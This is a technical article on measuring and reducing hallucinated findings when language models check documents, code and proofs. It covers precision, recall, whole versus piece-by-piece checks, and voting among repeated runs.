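# Cross-checking language-model findings with checks of different design and known reliability

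## What counts as a false finding and how a check's errors are measured

Language models now do much of the fault-finding in requirements documents, engineering diagrams and program code. A user gives the model an object to check, usually with a reference that the object should agree with, and asks for a list of faults. These lists mix real faults with faults that do not exist. One remedy is cross-checking, which runs several checks of different design on the same object and uses the more reliable ones to remove false entries from the results of the others.

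Findings need checking because a model that has to list faults tends to produce false ones, and people who receive many false reports stop reading them. The curl project, which maintains an open-source data-transfer program with billions of installations, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws on February 1, 2026, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now offers none. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes "the burnout of saying 'This isn't real' many times a day" in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that made-up reports nearly disappeared in spring 2026. The project now struggles with a large volume of mostly accurate reports. False positives remain a bottleneck for security teams elsewhere, and they were the larger class of model errors in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for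 Attack Investigations* (2026).

### Checks, findings and clearances

A *check* is one way of asking a language model to look for faults. It is defined by what the model sees and what question it has to answer, so the same model with a different prompt is a different check. Changing the prompt can change the error rates substantially. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had one model read the same scientific programs eight times under each of two task descriptions. The model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs at least once when the description opened with the whole research problem, and 36.0% when the description named only the step the program had to carry out. The share of defective programs the model flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

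A *finding* is a single fault that a check reports. If the fault does not exist, the finding is a *hallucinated finding*, or false positive. Stenberg's slides describe an extreme case, a report about a function that does not exist, with an invented debugger session and a crash that never happens. Most hallucinated findings are harder to spot. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted 4,190 explanations that five models, most of them now old, gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. In 48.2% the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. In another 14.1% it assumed a requirement that nobody had stated, in 13.2% it objected to boundary conditions that were correct, and in 11.7% it misread the specification. Complaints about style or efficiency were rare.

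A *clearance* is a check's verdict that an item it examined has no fault. The item may be a whole program, one sentence of a requirements document or one arrow in a diagram. Silence about an item is weaker than a clearance. If a check reads a long document and returns four findings, it has not cleared the remaining paragraphs, because nothing in its output shows that it examined them.

### Deciding whether a finding is false

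Whether a finding is real depends first on what it claims. In November 2026 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl reports of 45 security vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and called one completely wrong because its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Only 11% of the findings were therefore correct if they are judged as claims of a vulnerability, but 91% were correct if they are judged as claims that the code contained a problem. The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure.

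The reference can also be wrong. Most experiments on code use a test suite as the reference, so a program that passes is labelled correct and any finding against it counts as false. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models, then looked for inputs on which the "correct" programs failed. The search found defects in 79 programs whose labels had already passed an audit. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the reviewers had rejected 16.0% of the supposedly correct programs; correcting the labels reduced this to 5.9%. Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, so the lower figure may be slightly too low, but many of the apparent hallucinations were real findings. Dong had the same problem with test data he made himself, where flags on supposedly clean items pointed to real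 defects.

Bad labels also distort the count of missed faults. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing hardware, on pairs of correct and buggy modules. Six of the original 120 "buggy" modules behaved exactly like their correct counterparts and failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had seemed to miss.

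A check can also correctly call an item faulty but name the wrong fault. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly called a module buggy, using other models to judge the explanations and a human check of every explanation they marked as false. The explanation named the actual defect in 94% of cases. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but explained only 41% of them correctly. Scoring only the verdicts therefore overstates how well a check that rejects nearly everything performs, because some of its correct verdicts rest on hallucinated faults.

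### The error measures

Once the labels are settled, every item a check has examined falls into one of the table's four cells. For simplicity, we assume that an item has at most one fault and that a finding on a faulty item correctly identifies that fault.

| | Check reports a fault | Check clears the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is faulty** | real finding | missed fault |
| **Item is sound** | hallucinated finding | correct clearance |

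Four measures follow from it:

- *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real: real findings divided by all findings, down the first column.
- *Recall* is the share of real faults that the check reports: real findings divided by all faulty items, along the first row.
- The *miss rate* is the share of real faults that the check clears, or one minus recall.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the check reports as faulty: hallucinated findings divided by all sound items, along the second row.

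Papers use different names for these quantities, sometimes with reversed meanings. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false negative rate is the false-alarm rate here, and their false positive rate is the miss rate. Mahmud treats "buggy" as positive and calls a false alarm a "false rejection" and a miss a "false acceptance". A check that returns an open-ended list of faults in a document has no false-alarm rate until someone decides what the sound items are and counts them. A person can still work out its precision, and its recall against a set of known faults.

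### How precision depends on the share of faulty items

Suppose an object consists of 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, and a check has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The check reports 0.8 × 50 = 40 of the faulty items and misses 10. It also reports 0.1 × 950 = 95 of the sound ones. Of the 135 findings, 40 are real, so precision is about 30%. Most of the findings are false despite the low false-alarm rate because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1.

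With *p* for the share of items that are faulty, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same relation is easier to use as odds. The odds that a finding is real equal the starting odds that an item is faulty, multiplied by *r*/*f*. In the example, *r*/*f* is 8, so odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19. The factor of 8 depends on the check, and the starting odds depend on the object being checked. The next table keeps the same check and changes only the number of faulty items among the 1,000.

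| Faulty items | Real findings | Hallucinated findings | Precision | Share of cleared items that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 29.6% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47.1% | 97.6% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 88.9% | 81.8% |

Farrag's projections follow the same pattern at much lower error rates. With the corrected labels, the explain-and-fix reviewers missed 0.8% of buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of correct ones. The projected share of rejections that concern correct code is 34.7% if 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy and 12.1% if 30 are.

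Mahmud's benchmark, like many others, contains equal numbers of faulty and sound items, and a check's precision on such a set is higher than a user will see on material with few faults. Recall and false-alarm rate carry over better to that material, but they still depend on the kind of fault. For 42 hardware designs, Mahmud had both a version with a real bug and a version in which a program had injected a bug by changing a single operator. The twelve models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the injected bug in only 9 of 504.

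### Findings and clearances have separate reliabilities

Precision describes a check's findings only. Its clearances have a reliability of their own, the share of cleared items that are sound:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *r*)).

In the example with 50 faulty items, the check clears 855 sound items and 10 faulty ones, so 98.8% of its clearances are right, although 70% of its findings are wrong. But 95% of the items were already sound before any check ran, so the value of a clearance is that it lowers the chance that an item is faulty from 5% to about 1.2%.

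In Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1, an older model, is a real example of this type of check. It rejected 58.8% of the correct modules and missed 1.8% of the buggy ones. Of the 179 modules it rejected across 114 pairs, 112 (63%) were buggy, and of the 49 it cleared, 47 (96%) were correct. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while their false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. This imbalance is common but avoidable. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model, missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected only 1.8% of the correct modules.

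Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found the opposite profile. They gave Claude 5.5 models 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5, set to high effort, rejected 32 patches, 30 of them correctly (94%), and accepted 58, only 33 of them correctly (57%). Shen and colleagues calculated that if one patch in six were wrong, 91.2% of the patches it accepted would be correct, compared with 83.3% with no reviewer. If half were wrong, 67.5% of the accepted patches would be correct.

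The material and the prompt explain part of the contrast with GPT-4.1. Faults that a test suite missed are hard to see, and under the prompt, the reviewer was to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The labels are also disputable because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. Some of the 25 apparent misses may therefore be patches the reviewer was right to pass.

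A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most false findings. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge whether feedback on students' programs was valid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would be right 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

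### What cross-checking does with the two reliabilities

A cross-checking scheme runs several checks of different design on the same object and looks for conflicts, where one check reports a fault in an item that another has cleared. The more reliable check prevails, and if that check gave the clearance, the scheme drops the finding. MCeT (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025), a tool that compares software diagrams with written requirements, drops findings this way. A general ranking of the checks by quality is not enough to settle a conflict, because the outcome should depend on how reliable one check's findings are and how reliable the other's clearances are. GPT-4.1's clearances in Mahmud's test would carry weight against another check's findings, but its own findings would carry little. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the Django patches, the findings are more trustworthy than the clearances. As the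 table of four cells shows, the scheme loses a real finding whenever the overruling clearance is itself a missed fault.

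## Checking a document whole and checking it piece by piece

A check that finds no fault can count against a finding only if it could have detected the reported fault. What a check can detect depends on whether it compares the object with its reference as a whole or item by item. If it works item by item, it also depends on whether the items come from the object or from the reference.

### How the two designs run

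In a *holistic check*, the model receives the whole object and the whole reference in one call and gives a verdict or a list of faults. In a *decomposed check*, the object or the reference is split into small items, such as claims, sentences or steps of an argument. The model gives a verdict on each item, using the context supplied for it, and the verdicts are combined. This can all happen in one call, in which the model lists the items and marks each one, or each item can have its own call.

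Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared such designs on answers to factual questions. In condensed form, the prompts ask for the following:

- Holistic: Compare the answer with the reference as a whole. Judge correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, and do not break the answer into claims.
- Splitting the object: List the claims in the answer. For each one, decide whether the reference supports it.
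- Splitting the reference: List the claims in the reference. For each one, decide whether the answer contains it.

One test question asks for something that the carmaker Saipa manufactured. The reference names five cars, and the answer names two of them. Splitting the answer produces two claims, both supported by the reference, and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared the answer when prompted to check it this way. Splitting the reference produces five claims, three of which are missing from the answer, and the same model reported the answer as incomplete.

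A list of the claims in an answer cannot reveal a claim that is missing. A list made by splitting the reference can, but it leaves out anything the answer adds. If the answer had named all five cars and added a sixth that Saipa never built, all five entries on the list would have been covered, and the sixth car would have gone unchecked.

| Fault in the object | Splitting the object | Splitting the reference | Holistic check |
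|---|---|---|---|
| It contradicts the reference | Visible | Usually visible, as a reference claim that the object does not cover | Visible |
| It adds a claim that the reference does not support | Visible | Not visible | Visible |
| It omits something in the reference | Not visible | Visible | Visible |
| It relates correct statements wrongly, for example as cause and effect | Visible only if an item states the relation | Visible only if an item states the relation | Visible |

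A holistic check can in principle catch every kind of fault, but nothing in its design makes the model examine each item, and the model can confuse one kind of fault with another. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had four large models list the factual errors in summaries, given the source text. The best model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.67. The models often listed omitted details as errors, although they were instructed to check only the facts in the summary. They also tended not to flag statements that were true but absent from the source.

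A decomposed check can give less informative findings. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a summary says that the police ordered Amazon to stop operating, while the source says that they allowed Philips to continue. Marking this claim as false does not show whether the company, the authority or the order is wrong, but a free-text description of the fault does.

### Zhang's comparison of four designs

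Zhang tested the three prompts above and a fourth that splits both the answer and the reference. Each design used a single call and returned one of three verdicts: supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang ran all four designs on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, and the holistic and answer-splitting ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these four models.

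The questions came from three datasets, with 200 questions from each and two answers per question. One answer copied the reference word for word, and the other was faulty. For TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often answer wrongly, the faulty answer contradicted the reference, typically by stating a common misconception. For ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need an answer for each reading, and QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, the faulty answer omitted the second half of the expected answers.

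The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, in that order.

| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer | 97.5 / 97.75 / 96.25 | 77.75 / 56.5 / 55.0 | 97.5 / 92.75 / 95.25 |
| Holistic | 97.0 / 96.75 / 93.0 | 85.0 / 72.0 / 69.75 | 99.25 / 99.75 / 99.25 |
| Splitting the reference | 98.5 / 97.25 / 95.5 | 97.5 / 93.25 / 86.75 | 99.5 / 99.5 / 99.75 |
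| Splitting both | 98.0 / 98.0 / 96.75 | 90.0 / 80.25 / 75.5 | 98.25 / 98.75 / 99.25 |

On ASQA, the holistic check beat answer-splitting by 7.25 to 15.5 points across the four judges, and reference-splitting beat the holistic check by 12.5 to 21.3 points. Nearly all of the difference came from the half answers. GPT-4.1 labeled 16% of them as partial when it split the answer, 46.5% when it used the holistic prompt and 87% when it split the reference.

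On TruthfulQA the order reverses, with answer-splitting ahead of the holistic check by 0.5 to 3.25 points. The lead is statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Zhang suggests that going through the claims one by one helps a model notice contradictions, but did not test this explanation. Part of the lead also comes from differences in how severe a fault the checks reported. For the answer "You have to drive on the right side of the road", the reference answer is that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 labeled the answer unsupported with answer-splitting and partially supported with the holistic prompt. The table counts the "partially supported" label as an error, although it also indicates a fault.

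Splitting both sides in one prompt did not combine the strengths of the two directions. On ASQA it did better than the holistic check but clearly worse than splitting the reference alone. Some outputs may have listed a missing claim but still called the answer supported, and only that final verdict counted towards accuracy. Making a separate call for each direction would keep both lists as findings, but the comparison did not include this design.

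Prompt wording does not seem to explain the ASQA result. The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main answer-splitting prompt did not, so Zhang also tried an answer-splitting prompt that asked for completeness. On a sample of 50 answers, Opus 4.6 still reached only 78% with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three holistic prompts.

The designs also differ in how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) they use per call. On ASQA, splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic check, and splitting both used 71% to 74% more. On QAMPARI, which has long lists, splitting the reference used 63% to 69% more and barely improved accuracy, because the holistic check was already right more than 99% of the time.

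These accuracies depend on labels that Zhang made by rule. An ASQA answer counts as faulty if it omits half of the reference, even if everything in it is true and it answers the question. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that the rule had marked as partial. One of the nine gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it, and the question had asked only about ratification. Under the hand labels, answer-splitting was the most accurate method for all three judges and reference-splitting the least accurate, but the gaps were only a few answers and one person did the labelling.

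The main test is also weak evidence about false alarms, because every sound answer was an exact copy of its reference. When Zhang had two models write 100 new answers to ASQA questions, the reference-splitting check accepted only 16% to 38% of the complete texts, depending on the judge and the writer. Some of these answers did omit part of the reference, so the rejection rate is not a false-alarm rate. But the result shows that a reference-splitting check reports most freely written answers as incomplete when the reference contains more than the question requires.

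### Checking an argument step by step

Zhang's answers are short enough for a model to read easily in one pass. Splitting can help more with long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, measured the effect of length with triangles of sums. Each triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each later row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half of the triangles, a program changed one digit of one result.

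The holistic check showed the model the whole triangle and told it to examine every equation. The decomposed check had the model verify one addition at a time and showed it only the numbers involved. Each check's score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct triangles it accepted and the share of faulty triangles in which it located the first error. With Qwen2.5-72B, the holistic score fell from 99.6 for two starting numbers to 49.5 for eight, while the decomposed score fell only from 98.7 to 98.1.

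Results were more mixed for reasoning in ordinary language. Fang and colleagues used ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first wrong step. In their decomposed check, the model examined one paragraph at a time and could see all earlier paragraphs. Across six models and three sets of problems, this check located more errors than the holistic check in all 18 combinations, but it also rejected more correct solutions in ten of them. The largest increase in rejected correct solutions was for Llama 3.3 70B on olympiad problems, from 10.0% to 35.4%, while the share of errors located rose from 30.9% to 57.0%. In a batch with equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions, the holistic check would locate about three errors for every correct solution it rejected, and the paragraph check about 1.6. The holistic figures come from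 the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences in the prompts may account for part of the gap.

A check that catches more errors and also raises more false alarms may simply be stricter. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced this trade-off without changing the check's design, by shifting a model's internal activations towards rejection while it checked solutions step by step. The model then found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. Shifting the activations the other way had the opposite effect. Evidence that splitting helps a model tell sound steps from faulty ones therefore has to show that it finds more errors without accepting fewer correct solutions, or the reverse. Fang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on the olympiad problems meet this standard. The paragraph check raised the share of errors located from 25.4%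 to 30.1% and the share of correct solutions accepted from 46.0% to 74.9%.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which compares the designs at equal precision. In their method, a model rewrites a proof as self-contained modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. A separate call checks each module, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A final call reads all the error reports and sets aside minor objections, such as typos, depending on how strict the user wants the check to be.

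With GPT-5.4 mini, this modular method had higher recall than a single reading of the whole proof at every level of precision, on competition proofs, research papers and AI-written research proofs. On the competition proofs, both methods eventually found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular one reported fewer false errors. The 100 research papers, which are much longer, contained 109 known errors, and the modular method found clearly more of them than the single reading did.

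The written premises are important to the method. In one proof, an early lemma showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as if it showed that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The check found the mismatch because the module included what the lemma had actually proved. Rewriting a proof into modules can distort it, so Barkallah and colleagues added an optional step in which a model compares the modules with the original and repairs any differences.

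### When splitting adds noise

Research on fact-checking had already shown that splitting can do harm. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases in which a model judged a text correctly as a whole and wrongly after splitting. They found four types of error:

- Omitted context: the pieces leave out a key detail or a logical relation, such as a cause or a contrast.
- Ambiguity: a piece contains a pronoun or a phrase like "this event" whose meaning depended on the surrounding text.
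- Over-decomposition: the pieces repeat each other or break a simple fact into fragments.
- Altered meaning: a piece makes a statement that the original did not make.

One of their texts says that the success of the Su-57 fighter aircraft will depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore, a method for splitting text into claims, turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which no longer mentions the aircraft or what the factor affects. VeriScore, which keeps only claims that a source could confirm, left out the statement about success.

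Whether splitting claims did more harm than good depended on the checking model. On whole claims from Wikipedia, the fact-checking model Minicheck had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 80.0%. This fell to 71.1% when FActScore split each claim into about four pieces. The weaker model AlignScore improved slightly, from 54.8% to 56.9%.

Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let *A*(whole) be a checker's accuracy on the undivided text and *A*(piece) its accuracy on the smaller pieces. Let *e* be the chance that the search for evidence goes wrong for the whole text, and *E* the combined chance of an error from splitting the text and searching for evidence on every piece. Splitting then improves the result if

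*A*(piece) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*).

Suppose *e* is 0.05 and *E* is 0.15. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on pieces gains from splitting, because 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 is more than 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95 does worse, because 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 is less than 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. Hu and colleagues did not measure *E*, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot predict whether splitting would help a new checker.

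The number of pieces also affects accuracy. When Hu and colleagues split single-sentence texts into more pieces, the F1 score fell from 0.94 undivided to 0.85 with nine pieces. For six-sentence texts, it rose from 0.68 undivided to 0.79 with two pieces, then fell back to 0.68 with nine. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) argue that each checker has its own best piece size. However, they measured the checkers' confidence at each size, and on one of their two datasets a method that raised confidence hardly improved accuracy.

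Each piece also needs the right evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B judged the original rumours under different conditions. The scores are macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

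| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The undivided claim with all evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, all evidence repeated for each, no labels | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, all evidence repeated for each, human labels | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, matching evidence for each, no labels | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims, matching evidence for each, human labels | 0.627 |

The best result needed both matching evidence and human verdicts on the sub-claims, and an automatic check has no human verdicts. When Qwen3-14B predicted the labels itself, the score on a smaller test set was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset, splitting the claims and repeating all the evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. Checks on requirements or code have the same problem if they show the model one sentence or function without the passages it depends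 on, or with so much material that the relevant passage is hard to find.

A checker that sees too little context can raise false alarms. Fang and colleagues compared their paragraph check, which shows the model all earlier paragraphs, with PARC, an earlier method that has a model pick out the premises each step needs and then shows only those. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B located almost the same share of errors with both methods (41.7% with the paragraph check and 41.2% with PARC). But it accepted 80.7% of the correct solutions with the paragraph check and only 45.6% with PARC.

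Splitting can also make a check too strict, because a sub-question may require more than the original claim does. Chungkham (2025), in *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, gives the example of a true claim that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget included a big cut to the Centers for Disease Control. One generated sub-question was whether the proposed budget significantly reduced the agency's funding. Llama 3.1 8B also checked whether the cut had taken effect, found no evidence that it had, and marked the claim as conflicting.

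Chungkham examined 40 errors on true claims and found that 24 came from this kind of overreach. Splitting lowered the model's F1 score on true claims from 41.2 to 31.7, but raised it from 30.6 to 38.8 on claims that mixed truth and falsehood, where separate questions help isolate the false part. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no loss on true claims. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) also reports that sub-questions made numerical claims harder to check correctly, mainly because some were about points not central to the claim.

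### How false alarms add up over many items

A decomposed check has as many opportunities for a false alarm as it has items. If it reports a sound item as faulty with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one hallucinated finding in a document of *n* sound items is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Sound items | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 18.3% | 40.1% |
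| 50 | 22.2% | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm below 10% for a sound document of 100 items, the check can wrongly flag at most about one sound item in 950. If false alarms tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower, but the expected number is still the number of items times the false-alarm rate per item. Small rates are enough to explain the results on reasoning chains. If correct olympiad solutions had eight paragraphs each, a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per paragraph would account for Llama 3.3 70B rejecting 35.4% of them.

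A check's precision depends on the share of items that are faulty, so it falls when the same document is cut into smaller pieces, which adds items but not faults. Suppose a document has one fault and the check has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 2%. With 10 items, the check reports on average 0.8 real findings and 0.18 hallucinated ones, so about 82% of its findings are real. With 100 items, it still reports 0.8 real findings but 1.98 hallucinated ones, so about 29% are real. To keep the same precision, finer splitting has to reduce the false-alarm rate per item roughly in proportion to the number of items, or raise recall.

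The rule for combining verdicts can hide real faults as well as false alarms. Under the strictest rule, a document fails if any one item is faulty. Hu and colleagues instead took the harmonic mean of the scores for all pieces and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. Under that rule, a text with ten pieces that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.1 gets 0.54 and passes, although the low score may mark a real error. Keeping each finding separate avoids this loss but requires another way to remove hallucinated findings.

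### What this means for ranking checks

The experiments do not show that checking a document whole is generally better or worse than checking it piece by piece. The same check can perform very differently on different kinds of fault. In Zhang's comparison, GPT-4.1 with the answer-splitting prompt correctly labelled 96% of the misconceptions on TruthfulQA but 16% of the half answers on ASQA. In *Autorubric* (2026), which scores texts on one criterion at a time, a judge's recall was 0.70 for brevity and 0.14 for verbosity on the same test set. A single precision figure for each check, such as one might calculate for the three checks in MCeT, averages over differences this large.

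The design of a check does not always affect its accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judging one criterion at a time with judging a whole rubric at once, and found a clear difference in accuracy in only four combinations of judge and test panel. Users therefore have to measure whether two designs differ on the faults they care about before ranking one above the other.

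Suppose one check reports that an ASQA answer omits part of the reference, the chance that the omission is real is 50%, and GPT-4.1 then clears the answer. On Zhang's figures, that chance falls to 46% if the clearance came from the answer-splitting check, 35% if from the holistic check and 12% if from the reference-splitting check. This assumes that every wrong verdict on a half answer was a clearance and that the errors of the two checks are independent. A clearance from the answer-splitting check is almost no reason to drop the finding, however well that check performs on contradictions. A cross-checking scheme therefore needs to record the kind of fault reported in each finding and use the clearing check's measured reliability on that kind of fault.

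## Voting among repeated or parallel checks, and the mistakes they share

A language model's output varies from run to run, which can help expose false findings. *Self-consistency* means running the same check several times and keeping only the findings that recur. The votes can also come from parallel checks, such as one prompt given to several models. Voting doesn't require ranking the checks, and it can be one step in a larger scheme, as in MCeT. However, it cannot remove a mistake that most of the runs share.

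### The gain from independent runs

Suppose a check runs *k* times on one item, with *k* odd, and each run reports a fault with probability *q*. If the runs are independent, the probability that a majority of them report a fault is

*Q* = Σ C(*k*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *i* = *k*,

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *k*. For three runs this is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. On a sound item, *q* is the false-alarm rate, and a rate of 10% falls to 2.8% with three runs and 0.9% with five. On a faulty item, *q* is the recall, and a recall of 80% rises to 89.6% with three runs and 94.2% with five.

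Both rates improve because a majority vote pushes probabilities below one half towards zero and probabilities above one half towards one. For the same reason, voting makes a check that misses most faults worse, lowering a recall of 40% to 32% with five runs and 27% with nine. With such a check, the user can instead keep every finding that at least one run reports. With five independent runs, this raises a recall of 40% to 92%, but it also raises a false-alarm rate of 10% to 41%.

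If the check returns an open-ended list, someone also has to decide which findings from different runs describe the same fault. Matching too loosely merges different faults into one finding that looks well supported, and matching too strictly splits one fault into several findings with one vote each.

### Mistakes that recur in every run

The formula assumes that a false alarm is equally likely on every sound item. In practice, a model misreads some sound items every time. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 items were faulty, and the check had a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Suppose the model misreads 38 of the 950 sound items in every run and reports each of the other 912 with probability 1/16. A single run still produces 38 + 57 = 95 hallucinated findings on average, but voting has much less effect.

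| Runs | Real findings | Hallucinated findings, independent errors | Precision | Hallucinated findings, 38 items always misread | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 95 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 27 | 63% | 48 | 48% |
| 5 | 47 | 8 | 85% | 40 | 54% |
| 9 | 49 | 1 | 98% | 38 | 56% |

More runs cannbring the number of hallucinated findings below 38, because every run reports those 38. More runs also cannot recover faults that the model always misses. If it never notices 10 of the 50 faults and always notices the other 40, recall stays at 80% however often the check runs.

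*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) gives a test for such mistakes. The model answers a question once without random sampling and then 15 more times with it. If the first answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing as it, the mistake is a *self-consistent error*, which a vote among these answers cannot correct.

How common such errors are depends on the material. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions while changing the structure of the prompt, such as the order of the options. They use the term *prompt multiplicity* for when equally accurate prompts lead to different answers to individual questions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B stayed close to 29%, but its answer changed with the prompt on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was about 20%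 and its answer changed on 23% of the questions. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer under every prompt on at least 57% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with at most 48% on Med-HALT. The model is old and weak, so these percentages do not carry over to current models, but they show that one cannot tell from a stable accuracy figure whether a check repeats the same mistakes or makes different ones when the prompt changes.

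Ganesh and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect consistency, not correctness. One of their medical questions concerned a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, while its instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. A method that looks for disagreement between runs would flag the first model's answer and pass the second's.

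A stricter rule than a majority is to require every run to agree. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out the mathematics for a system that returns an answer only if *k* verifier calls all accept it. The same mathematics applies to a finding that survives only if *k* further runs all confirm it. Let *p* be the share of findings that are real at the start, and assume for now that every run confirms every real finding. Let *a* be the probability that one run confirms a given hallucinated finding. If *a* is the same for all hallucinated findings, the precision after *k* confirmations is

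*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*ᵏ).

If *a* differs between findings, the average of *a*ᵏ replaces *a*ᵏ. This average shrinks more slowly, because the hallucinated findings that survive the first runs are mostly the ones the model tends to confirm. Han calculated an example in which half the candidates are correct, the average *a* is 0.3 and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong candidate is also 0.3. The next table gives the share of correct candidates among the survivors.

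| Confirmations | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five confirmations, the true error rate is about 20 times what the independence formula predicts. If the model confirms some share *c* of the hallucinated findings every time, precision cannot exceed *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*). With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the limit is 91%.

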